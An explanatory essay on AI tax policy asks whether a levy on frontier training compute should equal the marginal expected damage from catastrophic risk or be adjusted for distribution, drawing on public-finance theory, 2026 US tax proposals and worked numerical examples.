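# Should a levy on frontier AI training compute equal marginal risk damage, or be adjusted for who bears it?

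## What a compute levy is, and two meanings of "who bears it"

A compute levy is a charge on the computing work used to train the most capable AI models. It follows an idea from the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that a government could tax a harmful activity, such as filling a town with factory smoke, so that the people who profit from it also pay for the harm. With AI, the harm is a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its model. A company that trains a bigger model keeps the profits if things go well, but most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

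Supporters of such a levy disagree about its rate. Some would set it equal to the expected harm from extra training and address fairness through the income tax. Others would raise or lower it according to who ends up poorer. Some economists would rather not tax compute at all, because it is an input to production and not something people consume.

To train a model, a developer feeds it data in batches and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch to improve its predictions. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Frontier training compute is the number of these operations used to train the most capable models. Lawmakers have set different thresholds for the frontier. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵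 FLOP, while California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶.

Developers now seldom publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders estimate it from chips, power and time. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes such estimates, put the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about $490 million. The largest runs of 2026 are presumably bigger. At that rate, a dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is a convenient unit for the levy. A charge of ten cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP would have added about $50 million to the cost of training Grok 4, and a charge of one dollar would have roughly doubled it.

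The levy would count only training operations. A tax on chip purchases applies however the buyer uses the chips, and a tax on data centres or their electricity also covers film streaming and bank records. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes when people use it, leaves out almost all training of new models. They also warn against defining training too broadly. Nearly every company that builds a product on someone else's model trains it a little further, and a tax on all training would push these companies towards models that suit them less well. A threshold would exempt them, though Faivre and Cen expect firms to restructure around any cutoff.

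### One factory, with numbers

Suppose, as a simpler case, that a soap factory sells 60 crates a week at $100 each. The waste from each crate runs into a river and kills $20 worth of fish that a downstream fishery would have sold. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the fish, so the loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and is missing from the price. Marginal damage is the harm to others from one more unit of the activity, which here is $20 for every crate.

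A tax equal to marginal damage, here $20 a crate, is called a Pigouvian tax. Suppose that every $2 of tax cuts weekly sales by one crate. A $20 tax then cuts sales from 60 crates to 50. Buyers would have paid up to $20 more for each of those ten crates than it cost to make, so the lost sales forgo $100 of value in total. The fishery gains $200, which leaves the town $100 a week better off.

If the tax doubles to $40, ten more crates disappear. These were worth more than the first ten to the people who made and used them, between $20 and $40 each above cost, or $300 in total. The fishery gains only another $200, so the second step loses the $100 that the first step gained, and the town is no better off than with no tax. This is the basic reason to be cautious about moving a corrective tax away from marginal damage. A move of any size costs something, and whoever proposes it has to show a benefit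 that the calculation leaves out.

The factory sends the whole $20 to the treasury but bears only half of it in this example. The price to buyers rises to $110 and the factory keeps $90, so each side loses $10 a crate. Economists call this final division of the burden incidence, regardless of who sends the payment. It depends on how easily each side can turn to alternatives. If buyers could switch to another brand at $100, the factory would bear nearly all of the $20.

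Incidence also determines whether a tax is regressive, meaning it takes a larger share of income from poorer people than from richer ones. The soap tax is regressive. A household that earns $20,000 a year and buys one crate pays an extra $10, or 0.05 percent of its income, while a household that earns $200,000 and buys three crates pays an extra $30, or 0.015 percent.

Most taxes don't correct a harm like the dead fish. If the factory had been clean, the same $20 tax would have raised $1,000 a week but cost buyers and the owner $1,100, because ten worthwhile crates would have gone unmade. The $100 difference is the loss from a distorting tax. A tax on wages causes a similar loss when people work fewer hours or turn down a promotion, so each dollar it raises costs the public more than a dollar. A corrective tax can reduce this loss if its revenue replaces some of the income tax. But it also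 raises prices, so an hour's work buys less, which discourages work further.

So far a dollar has counted the same whoever has it. A welfare weight is how much a policy-maker values one more dollar for a given person, and unequal weights can reverse the answer. Suppose the policy-maker gives soap buyers a weight of two because they are poor, and everyone else a weight of one. The first dollar of tax raises the price by 50 cents, which costs buyers about $30 a week, counted as $60. The owner loses $30, the treasury gains $60 and the fishery gains $10, so the sum is minus $20. With these weights, even a tiny tax on soap does more harm than good unless there is some other way to help the buyers. If the treasury gives its $60 back to them, the sum becomes positive.

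If the fishery's crew has the weight of two instead, and everyone else has a weight of one, the conclusion reverses. Each crate then does $40 of weighted damage, and the best rate is $40.

### Who bears the levy, and who bears the catastrophe

People often confuse two questions when they say that a levy should depend on "who bears it". In that example, they may mean the people who pay for soap or the people who lose the fish.

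A compute levy could fall on shareholders, customers or workers. Shareholders bear it if developers cannot raise their prices, perhaps because competitors in other countries pay no levy. Customers bear it if every serious developer pays the levy and passes it on. Workers bear some of it if developers respond by hiring fewer people or paying them less, and the effects on wages elsewhere could be larger than those inside the AI companies. Faivre and Cen think an AI tax could be regressive if firms shift it onto lower-income users or onto small businesses that build on their models. They add, correctly, that a corrective tax often works by raising the price so that people buy less of the harmful thing. A policy-maker may therefore want the price to rise even while regretting who pays it.

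The other side is everyone a catastrophe could hurt, a much larger group. Marginal damage here means expected damage, which is the rise in the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss if it happens. To use invented numbers, if a training run raised the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in a million, its expected damage would be $100 million. Spread evenly over a run the size of Grok 4's, that comes to 20 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Real estimates are much harder to obtain, and Faivre and Cen call both the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative".

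Even a firm figure for the damage would not settle whose losses it should include. An engineered pandemic would probably be worst for people with no savings and no good hospital nearby. Many of the victims could live in countries that have no frontier developers, no vote on the levy and no share of its revenue. If the disaster were permanent, most of the people it harmed would not have been born yet. The usual methods for valuing a risk of death in money start from what people would pay to avoid it, and poor people can pay less. A rate that looks neutral may therefore already give less weight to risks faced by poor people.

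The answers to the two questions can justify opposite changes to the rate. A levy could easily affect both poor customers, which is a reason to lower the rate, and poor victims, which is a reason to raise it. A legislator therefore can't tell from "adjusted for who bears it" alone whether to raise or lower the rate.

They also differ in geography. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, objects in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that if the United States taxes AI, the work "goes elsewhere". A town worried about a data centre's effect on its water supply is relieved of that problem if the data centre goes elsewhere. But if a training run moves abroad, the United States loses the jobs and tax payments while the risk of a global catastrophe stays roughly the same. So relocation is a more serious objection to a levy on catastrophic risk than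 to the local taxes that legislators have mostly been writing.

### The tax proposals of 2026

American politicians and researchers proposed many AI taxes in 2026. In August, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff published *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) on behalf of Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the committee's senior Democrat. Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House on 6 August. Osmonbekov (2026) sets out the bill's rates in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Leddy's survey, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, includes a narrower House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon. Virginia has a tax in force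 (Virginia General Assembly, *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, catalogues options.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's excise | Gross receipts of data-centre operators | A low single-digit percentage | Help for workers and communities |
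| House token tax | Value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever yields more | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less; higher above that | A public jobs programme |
| Salinas's bill | Electricity at data centres above one megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| Virginia's tax | Electricity at data centres | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, July 2026 to June 2028 | Up to $600 million a year for the state's general fund |
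| Ramzanali's list | 34 options, from water fees to a wealth tax | Varies | Revenue, community costs, fewer layoffs, a check on concentrated power |
| Faivre and Cen | Several possible bases | No figure | Correcting harm, redistribution, paying for oversight |

None of these bases its rate on catastrophic risk. Ramzanali's 34 entries cover robotaxis and surveillance advertising, but none is a levy on training compute. The closest are taxes on cloud computing, computer equipment and data-centre electricity.

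Wyden's excise would cover frontier training only as one of many uses of data centres. Many of the largest developers and cloud companies use their own data centres and so sell nothing that a receipts tax could cover. For the biggest operators (for example, those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets), the committee's staff would therefore calculate minimum receipts as costs plus a profit margin. At a rate of 3 percent, for instance, the tax on a training run with costs like those of Grok 4 might be about $15 million. The same rate would apply to a data centre full of holiday photographs. The staff also expect the tax to fall mainly on "those causing the data center boom and most able to pay", because very large companies make most of the investment. Those companies would send the payment, but they might bear only part of it, just as the soap factory sent the whole payment and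 bore half.

Virginia's tax comes closer to a charge for harm, at least on paper. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) treats electricity as "a reasonable proxy" for the costs that data centres impose on others. The refund rule doesn't fit that reading well. The state keeps no more than $600 million a year and returns the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Collections reach the cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, an average load of roughly 6,200 megawatts. News From The States puts the industry's 2024 demand at about 5,050 megawatts. Past the cap, the industry as a whole pays nothing for using more power, however much strain the grid is under, whereas a Pigouvian tax would keep charging. The tax would do very little to slow frontier training in any case. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took about 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity,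 on which Virginia would have collected $3.4 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the run.

The House bill ties its tax rate to a harm, unemployment, so that the jobs programme can grow when people need it, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. The trigger is the national unemployment rate, whatever its cause, so a recession that began in the housing market would raise the tax on AI. Another fee, summarized by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, does price a unit of damage. It charges data centres for emissions above a baseline, starting at $20 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent and rising each year by inflation plus $10. A levy on catastrophic risk would take the same form, with risk in place of carbon. However, decades of research into the effects of a ton of carbon were available when the emissions fee was designed, and nobody has a comparable record for a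 FLOP.

Casar has argued in The American Prospect that an AI tax should slow down job losses and also pay for new jobs. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a commentary for the Tax Policy Center, doubt that one tax can do much of both, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI also shrinks its own base. They criticize a compute levy on the same grounds, since it discourages the training that improves models and its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. This criticism seems right for a tax meant to raise revenue, but it has less force against a corrective levy, which is meant to discourage some training and raises revenue only as a by-product. In the soap example, a treasury that wanted only money would charge $60 a crate and collect $1,800 a week from the 30 crates still sold. The rate that suits the town is $20, which raises $1,000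 a week.

The purpose of a levy therefore has to be decided before its rate. Faivre and Cen, the most useful of these sources on this point, separate three reasons to tax AI. A corrective tax makes harmful activity more expensive so that firms do less of it, and its rate should be close to marginal damage. A redistributive tax moves money from those who gain from AI to those who lose from it, such as residents near data centres with higher electricity bills or illustrators whose work went into training data. A tax can also fund regulators, who need auditors and technical staff that legislatures tend to underfund. For redistribution and oversight, Faivre and Cen would set the lowest rate that raises enough money.

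They count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, for the standard reason that firms take the gains from frontier development but do not factor the risk into their decisions about how far to scale. Yet for the dangers of large models they suggest excess-profit and windfall taxes, which they concede do not price any particular harm at the margin. They mention frontier training compute as a possible base for the oversight tax, and they note that the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have considered compute as a source of revenue. They do not propose a corrective tax for the risk they describe. A windfall tax would take money from a developer after a profitable model but leave its incentives to train the next one largely unchanged.

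Economists are divided between four positions on how a government should price catastrophic risk. The first is that the levy should equal marginal damage, because the income tax can address fairness with less waste. The second is that the rate should differ from marginal damage if rich and poor people would buy different amounts of AI even on equal incomes, because an income tax cannot account for differences in tastes. The third is that governments should tax consumption or profits instead of compute, because taxing an input leaves the economy producing less than it could. The fourth is that the levy should be adjusted because AI raises some people's wages and lowers others', so a tax that slows its development changes the distribution of income before income tax.

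## The case for setting the levy at marginal damage

Economists who want the levy to equal marginal damage start from a theorem about taxes on ordinary goods. In *The Design of Tax Structure*, Atkinson and Stiglitz (1976) showed that, under certain conditions, a government with an income tax should not also tax some goods more heavily than others, even goods like perfume that rich people buy more of. Jacobs and Boadway (2014) restate the conditions. The government can choose whatever income tax it likes at each level of income. People have the same tastes and differ only in how much they can earn. How they divide their spending among goods does not depend on how much they work, which economists call weak separability.

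A tax on perfume takes money from high earners, but an income tax can take the same money from the same people. Both taxes reduce what an extra hour of work buys, so they discourage work equally. The perfume tax does further damage because it leads some people to give up perfume they would have bought at cost. The government does better to collect the money through the income tax alone.

Stiglitz (2018), in *Pareto efficient taxation and expenditures*, explains the result by what the government can't observe. A surgeon who works one day a week may report the same income as a full-time clerk. The government would like to tax the surgeon more, because the surgeon could earn far more, but it sees only their incomes. Taxing particular goods would help if the two bought different things. But if they have the same tastes, and free time doesn't affect what people buy, they buy the same things and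 the government can't use a tax on goods to tell them apart.

*Optimal Control of Externalities in the Presence of Income Taxation* (Kaplow 2006, published 2012) extended the theorem to goods that harm others. It found that the relative prices of goods should match what they cost to make plus any marginal damage, whoever buys them. It also dropped the condition that the income tax be a good one to begin with, as long as the government can change it.

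### The proof, with two people

Kaplow writes each person's wellbeing as u(v(x, e), l), where x is the list of goods the person buys, e is the harm done by everybody's purchases and l is the person's work. Goods and harms affect wellbeing only through v, so the amount a person works has no effect on which basket of goods they prefer, an assumption called weak separability. He measures the marginal damage from each good by what everyone together would pay to avoid it. In his distribution-neutral reform, the government sets the tax on each good equal to that amount and adjusts the income tax so that people at every income can still afford what they bought before.

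Suppose two people have the same tastes, but one earns $40,000 a year and spends $800 on AI products, while the other earns $200,000 and spends $2,400. Each dollar spent on AI products at pre-levy prices adds ten cents of expected catastrophic harm, and developers pass on the whole levy, so prices rise by 10 percent. If neither person changes what they buy, the levy costs them $80 and $240. That is 0.2 percent of the lower income and 0.12 percent of the higher one, so the levy is regressive.

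The government now cuts income tax by $80 for people who earn $40,000 and by $240 for people who earn $200,000. Both can afford exactly what they bought before, and the $320 that the levy collects pays for the cuts.

The cuts also leave the reward for work unchanged. Suppose the lower earner is considering training for a job that pays $200,000. In that job she would buy more AI products and pay $160 more in levy, but her tax cut would also be $160 larger, so she would gain as much from the move as before. Kaplow proves this for every income. The reform doesn't change how much satisfaction a person can get from any given income, so the same job and hours will suit them as before. The argument would fail if her tastes differed from those of the current high earner, or if longer hours changed what she bought, because a cut of $240 would then be the wrong amount for her.

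In practice, people would buy less at the higher price. Suppose both buy a tenth less, which is $80 and $240 worth of AI products at the old prices. On average, each dollar's worth they give up was worth about $1.05 to them and would now cost $1.10, so they gain about five cents on each by spending the money on something else, for total gains of $4 and $12. The treasury could take back this $16 through the income tax and leave both people as well off as they were at the start.

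The $320 drop in purchases also reduces expected harm by $32, or ten cents per dollar. Levy revenue falls by the same $32, from $320 to $288. The two amounts match because the levy equals the harm from each unit, and the proof depends on this match. Suppose these two people are the whole economy, and the lower risk is worth $8 to one and $24 to the other. The treasury can raise their income taxes by those amounts to replace the lost revenue, and neither person is worse off than before the levy.

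The treasury still has the $16. It can give $8 to each person, leaving both better off than with no levy. Kaplow notes that people may work slightly less once they are richer, which would use up some but not all of the surplus.

The result holds whatever welfare weights a policy-maker uses, because everyone gains. The income tax provides a separate way to help poor buyers, which the soap example lacked.

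A legislator who dislikes the regressive levy might halve it to 5 percent. This saves the lower earner about $40 a year and the higher earner about $120, so three-quarters of the relief goes to the person on $200,000. It also gives up half the reduction in harm. Income tax cuts could deliver the same relief at less cost. Ignoring the benefit of lower risk, a 5 percent levy leaves the two people $39 and $117 worse off than no levy, and so does a 10 percent levy combined with tax cuts of $37 and $111. The treasury collects $12 less under the second policy, but expected harm is $16 lower. Halving the levy therefore wastes $4 a year per pair of people, or $400 million a year across 100 million such pairs.

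The waste is small compared with the benefit of having a levy at all. In this example, a levy at half the right rate still secures $12 of the possible $16, and one at three-quarters of the right rate secures $15. A modest departure from marginal damage therefore loses little, and the levy need not match it exactly. But under the conditions of Kaplow's proof, even a small departure achieves nothing that the income tax could not.

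Kaplow would allow the redistribution that Faivre and Cen want from AI taxes. The treasury could pay each person $160 out of the levy instead of $80 and $240, which would leave the lower earner $80 better off and reduce the gain from moving to the better job by $160. But it could make the same transfer without a levy on AI, and that would reduce work by about as much. Kaplow would therefore judge the levy by its effect on harm and report the redistribution separately.

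The proof applies to a government that sets every tax on goods at the right level at once. A legislature that introduced a compute levy would be changing only one tax, and Kaplow warns that this can backfire. The levy may achieve little if customers switch to another undertaxed good that does as much harm, such as foreign models that carry the same risk but no levy. A partial reform like this passes Kaplow's test if people could be as satisfied as before while using fewer resources, counting the resources needed to make up for any harm. Whether it passes does not depend on how the burden is divided between rich and poor.

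### Adding the charge for harm to other taxes

Governments also tax goods for reasons other than harm. A levy on compute might be added to sales taxes and perhaps a token tax like the one in the House bill. In 1975 the economist Agnar Sandmo worked out how the best set of taxes changes when one of the taxed goods harms other people. He found that the harm appears only in the formula for the harmful good's tax, as a separate term, which economists call additivity. If a government had good reason to tax AI products at 3 percent even if they were harmless, and the charge for harm were 10 percent, the total would be 13 percent. The two parts can still affect each other's size, since a levy changes how much people buy.

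The result holds under a range of assumptions. Shinotsuka and Sumino (2005), in *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities*, derived it for identical consumers even when the harm affects what people buy and demand for one good depends on the price of another, two possibilities that are usually ruled out by assumption. According to *Redistribution and optimal mixed taxation in the presence of consumption externalities*, it also holds alongside redistributive taxes if the externality is "atmospheric", meaning that only the total amount of the harmful activity matters. A second *Note on Optimal Taxation in the Presence of Externalities* extends it to almost any combination of other taxes, provided that the government can tax the externality directly. This condition is a problem for a compute levy, which would tax computing operations rather than risk.

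Additivity is a reason to charge only the activity that causes the harm. If the danger comes from frontier training, a legislature should not also put a surcharge on office computers or on the electricity used to stream films. The same reasoning helps answer an objection from the economist Brian Albrecht. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, he accepts that governments should tax harmful activities at their marginal external cost, but he thinks compute plausibly has external benefits too, because chip makers get better with practice and other developers learn from each training run. Kaplow's formula treats such benefits as negative damage, so if a unit of training did 20 cents of harm and taught outsiders something worth five cents, the levy should be 15 cents. For the benefits from making chips, governments should subsidize chip making rather than lower the charge on the most dangerous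 use of chips.

Additivity alone doesn't make the corrective part of the levy equal to marginal damage. In Sandmo's formula, that part is marginal damage divided by the marginal cost of public funds, which is what the public loses when the treasury raises one more dollar. If the public loses more than a dollar, the levy should be below marginal damage.

### Whether existing taxes call for a lower rate

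Lans Bovenberg and Ruud de Mooij made this argument famous in 1994. They concluded that with distorting taxes already in place, "the optimal pollution tax typically lies below the Pigouvian tax" (quoted in Jacobs and de Mooij 2011, an early version of *Pigou Meets Mirrlees*). A pollution tax discourages work by raising prices. The government can use the revenue to cut the tax on wages, but the revenue shrinks as people avoid the polluting good, and the cut never quite makes up for the higher prices. People enjoy the cleaner air whether they work or not, so cleaner air doesn't restore the incentive to work.

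The discount could be large. In *Pigou meets Mirrlees*, Jacobs and de Mooij (2015) give the example of carbon that does $33 of damage per tonne. If raising a dollar costs the public $1.30, the tax should be only about $25. By the same reasoning, the levy on a training run that did 20 cents of expected harm per 10¹⁸ FLOP should be about 15 cents. The discount grows as existing taxes get heavier. De Mooij and Bovenberg (1994) found that high costs of existing taxes weaken the case for environmental taxes, although many people had thought they strengthen it.

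Kaplow thinks such results come from redistribution that the models contain but do not count. In his proof, the government fills the $32 hole in its revenue by raising each person's income tax by what the lower risk is worth to them, $8 for the lower earner and $24 for the higher earner. Suppose it instead fills the hole with an equal percentage tax on all earnings. The lower earner then pays $5.33 and the higher earner $26.67, which shifts $2.67 from the richer person to the poorer one. Someone who moves from the lower income to the higher one now pays about $21 more in tax for $16 more in safety, so they gain slightly less from working harder than before. This weaker incentive to work is a real loss, but it comes from the redistribution. If everyone in the model is identical, nobody can benefit from redistribution, so the model includes only the loss.

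De Mooij later came to hold a similar view. In the 2011 version, Jacobs and de Mooij call the earlier results "flawed", including his own. They point out that if everyone were identical, a government would have no reason to tax wages, because it could charge everyone the same fixed sum, which discourages nobody from working. Governments tax wages because some people earn much more than others and a fixed sum would be hard on the poor. A model of the income tax therefore has to include people with different earning power and count greater equality as a benefit.

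Once it does, the discount disappears under the best tax system. Jacobs and de Mooij define the cost of public funds as the value of a dollar in the treasury divided by the average value of a dollar in private hands. If the government can give everyone the same payment or tax credit, it can raise a dollar per person by cutting that payment by a dollar. This distorts nothing, so the cost is one. If the last dollar raised by the wage tax did more harm through lost work than good through greater equality, the government would lower the wage tax and cut the payment instead. If it did more good than harm, the government would do the reverse. Under the best system the two effects cancel, so the cost of public funds is one however the government raises the money.

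Real tax systems may be far from optimal, and Jacobs and de Mooij also analyse that case. If wage taxes have no effect of their own on purchases of the harmful good, their formula for the cost of public funds reduces to (1 − equality gain) ÷ (1 − loss from distorted work). The gain and the loss are both measured per dollar that a wage tax rise would bring in if nobody changed their behaviour. The table applies this formula to a unit of training that does 20 cents of harm, using invented wage tax figures.

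| Loss from distorted work | Gain from greater equality | Cost of public funds | Corrective part of the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | None, as when everyone is identical | 1.33 | 15 cents |
| 25 cents | 25 cents | 1.00 | 20 cents |
| 25 cents | 40 cents | 0.80 | 25 cents |

The 1994 discount, which sets the levy below marginal damage, is right if the government redistributes more than it should, or if nobody values equality. If the government redistributes too little, the levy should be above marginal damage. Jacobs and de Mooij conclude that an economist who puts the cost of public funds above one has taken a political position in favour of less redistribution, perhaps without noticing. Cutting the income tax would be a more direct way to reduce redistribution.

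They advise assuming a cost of one in practical work, on the grounds that politicians compete for votes until no profitable change to the tax system remains. That seems too optimistic about politics, since many tax rules survive only because nobody can assemble a majority to change them. But a legislator can reject a standing discount without that assumption. If nobody knows whether the tax system redistributes too much or too little, the error could go either way, and marginal damage is a reasonable level for the levy. The levy also need not vary with a country's taste for equality. On this account, a country with high wage taxes has no reason to charge less for a unit of global risk than a country with low ones.

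Part of the dispute is about units. Jaeger (2001), in *Environmental and Distortionary Taxes in Perspective*, uses Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder's figures for an economy with a 40 percent tax on wages. If households would pay $100 to avoid some harm, the best tax on it in that model is $88, which is 12 percent below the usual measure of the harm. Jaeger converts the harm into dollars differently. An extra dollar of income is worth more to society than to the household that receives it, because it also affects how much tax the treasury collects. Measured in these more valuable dollars, the harm comes to about $64, so the same $88 tax is 38 percent above it.

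*Second-Best Pollution Taxes* (1997) identifies another such ambiguity. The 1994 result concerns the gap between the taxes on a dirty good and a clean one. If a government taxed all purchases instead of wages, AI products would bear the general rate plus the levy, and that total could exceed marginal damage even if the gap did not.

Estimates of catastrophic harm usually use the household measure, so it is the relevant one here. On the figures Jaeger uses, existing taxes could justify cutting the rate from 20 cents to about 18 at most. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would move the rate to two cents or two dollars.

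### When work and the income tax complicate the rate

Stiglitz writes that he and Atkinson "never thought that the separability assumption was plausible". People with more free time have more use for skis, for example, so a part-time surgeon would buy more of them than a full-time clerk with the same income. A tax on skis would therefore fall more heavily on people who could earn more than they do. Governments should tax goods that go with leisure somewhat more, and goods that go with work somewhat less, whether or not those goods harm anyone.

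Evidence from other goods supports the doubt. Jacobs and de Mooij cite British studies that reject weak separability and find that household fuel goes with leisure and motor fuel with work, but also an American study that finds petrol goes with leisure. If economists disagree about petrol, they are unlikely to know the answer for AI. A coding assistant presumably goes with work and a companion chatbot with leisure, and the same training run may serve both.

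Stiglitz gives two conditions, either of which is enough to make a plain Pigouvian charge right. One is that how much people work has no effect on how they divide their spending, as in Kaplow's proof. The other is that the harm has no effect on how people choose between goods or between work and leisure. Under this second condition, the government first sets whatever taxes would suit the goods if they were harmless, then adds the full marginal damage. Catastrophic risk probably meets this condition. Kaplow gives the contrasting example of dirty beaches, a harm that should stay slightly undertaxed because cleaner beaches might tempt people to take more days off. Reducing the chance of an engineered pandemic by one in a million is unlikely to change anyone's working week. So even if AI products deserve an ordinary tax or subsidy because of how they affect work, the charge for catastrophic risk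 should still equal marginal damage.

If neither condition holds, Stiglitz would adjust the charge depending on whether the charge makes it easier or harder for able people to pass as low earners. Both conditions also rely on the assumption that relative wages are fixed. That assumption is doubtful for AI, and this doubt is the basis of the argument for a levy that responds to wages.

The requirement that the income tax be fully adjustable is harder to dismiss. Kaplow's proof works from any starting point, but only if the government can change the tax by a different amount at every income. Stiglitz calls this proviso "critical", because there are administrative and political reasons for a tax with only a few rates. Jacobs and de Mooij ask why a government that could adjust its tax so finely would not already have chosen the best one. Their own result doesn't require the compensating cuts,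 but it does require the tax system to be the best available.

With only two people, even a flat tax can compensate both for the levy. A credit of $40 for everyone and a cut of a tenth of a percentage point in the tax rate give $80 to the person on $40,000 and $240 to the person on $200,000. Suppose a third person earns $100,000 and spends $1,800 on AI products. The levy costs this person $180, but the same credit and rate cut return only $140. A flat tax can compensate everyone only if spending on AI rises in a straight line with income. Stiglitz credits Angus Deaton with the corresponding theorem, that if spending on every good rises in a straight line with income and weak separability holds, the best flat income tax leaves no reason to tax one harmless good more than another.

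Otherwise the levy may have to do a little of the redistribution. Jacobs and de Mooij find that under a flat income tax, the best charge may be below marginal damage if poorer people spend relatively more on the harmful good, and above it if richer people do. Most income taxes have several brackets and credits, which can follow people's spending more closely than a single rate. One extra bracket would shrink the $40 error in this example, if a legislature would pass it.

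## The case for adjusting the levy when rich and poor have different tastes

The person earning $40,000 now spends $800 a year on AI products. Kaplow's proof depends on what she would buy if she earned $200,000. If she had the same tastes as the high earner, she would also spend $2,400, and her larger tax cut would cover her larger levy.

Suppose instead that she cares less for AI than the high earner does, and would spend only $1,600 if she earned $200,000. Moving up would cost her $80 more under a 10 percent levy. Her income tax cut would still grow by $160, because the treasury bases it on what people who earn $200,000 actually spend. The reform therefore makes the better job worth $80 a year more to her. If she takes it, the treasury collects far more income tax from her.

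She might also value AI more than the high earner does, and spend $3,200 on it if she earned the higher income. If she moved up, she would then pay $240 more in levy but get only $160 more in tax relief, so the same reform would make the better job worth $80 less to her.

A legislator who knows only what the two people spend today can't tell which of these is true. The levy is equally regressive in every case, yet the best rate is above marginal damage if she would spend $1,600, equal to it if she would spend $2,400, and below it if she would spend $3,200. So regressivity alone is no reason to lower the levy. The best rate depends on how much of the spending gap between rich and poor is an income effect, which would disappear if poor people had more money, and how much is a taste difference, which would remain. Economists include habits and circumstances in "taste" here, such as living somewhere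 with no bus.

When high earners have the stronger taste for AI, raising the levy slightly above marginal damage costs very little. If it rises from 10 percent to 11, the two people together give up another $32 worth of AI products. They valued these products at only about half a cent per dollar more than the full cost, including the harm, so the loss is 16 cents a year. The increase also makes the better job about $7 a year more attractive to the lower earner. If income tax takes 30 percent, each person who moves to that job adds $48,000 a year in tax revenue, so the increase pays for itself if one lower earner in 300,000 moves because of it. The next percentage point costs 48 cents and the one after that 80 cents, for about the same gain, so the levy should stop rising at some point.

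Saez (2002), in *The Desirability of Commodity Taxation under Non-Linear Income Taxation and Heterogeneous Tastes*, gives a general test. Suppose a group of people worked slightly less, so that they earned the same as the group just below them. If they would still buy more of some good than that group does, the government should tax the good, even if it harms nobody. If they would buy less, the government should subsidize it. Saez gives cigarettes as an example of a good that high earners like less, since they smoke less and this clearly isn't because they have more money. The comparison also includes the effect of free time, as with Stiglitz's skis.

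The gain in this test comes entirely from work incentives, because a tax on something high earners especially like takes money from them while discouraging work less than an income tax would. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2025) also finds that when tastes differ, intervening in particular markets as well as taxing income can help.

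Saez adds the conditions that people with the same income change their work equally readily, however much of the good they buy, and that the government has no reason to favour those who buy more. In Saez's example, the second condition fails for medical care because a sick person has less left to live on than a healthy person with the same income. It may also fail for some AI users, such as a blind person who pays for a model that describes what is in front of a camera.

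### How large the adjustment should be

Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025), in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, work out the rate. They pair a small rise in a corrective tax with the same kind of income tax cuts as Kaplow. If high earners have the stronger taste for the good, people work more and pay more income tax. People also buy less of the taxed good because it costs more, but then buy a little more of it because they earn more. These changes in purchases matter only if the tax differs from the damage, since otherwise buyers already pay the full cost. At the best rate, the gains and losses cancel. Leaving out one small term, this gives:

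rate − marginal damage = taste elasticity × (income elasticity ÷ purchase elasticity) × (1 + rate) × income tax rate ÷ (1 − income tax rate)

The taste elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise from one income level to an income 1 percent higher, after subtracting the rise that the extra income alone would cause. It is about 0.25 for the lower earner who would spend $1,600. The income elasticity is the percentage by which people raise their earnings when they can keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. The purchase elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price, including the tax, rises by 1 percent.

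The adjustment should be larger if people easily change how much they work, because the gain comes from the extra work, and smaller if they easily change how much they buy, because each cent of overcharging then prevents more worthwhile purchases. With no income tax there would be no adjustment, since the treasury would gain nothing from extra work. The omitted term accounts for people spending some of their extra earnings on the taxed good. If they spend about a cent of each extra dollar on AI, including the term would change the rates below by less than a hundredth of a cent.

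Suppose a good does 40 cents of damage per dollar spent on it, the income tax rate is 30 percent, the income elasticity is 0.3, the purchase elasticity is 1 and the taste elasticity is 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.3 × (1 + rate) × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.026 × (1 + rate). Solving the equation gives a rate of about 0.437, so the tax should be 43.7 cents per dollar, 3.7 cents above the damage. The table shows the results for other levels of damage and other tastes.

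| Taste elasticity | Best tax on a harmless good | If damage is 10 cents | If damage is 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (low earners like it more) | −2.5 cents | 7.2 cents | 36.5 cents |
| 0 (same tastes) | 0 | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| 0.2 (high earners like it more) | 2.6 cents | 12.9 cents | 43.7 cents |

The adjustment hardly depends on the damage, which follows from Sandmo's additivity. It is about 3 cents whether the good does 40 cents of harm or none, so it changes a small charge for harm by a much larger percentage than a big one.

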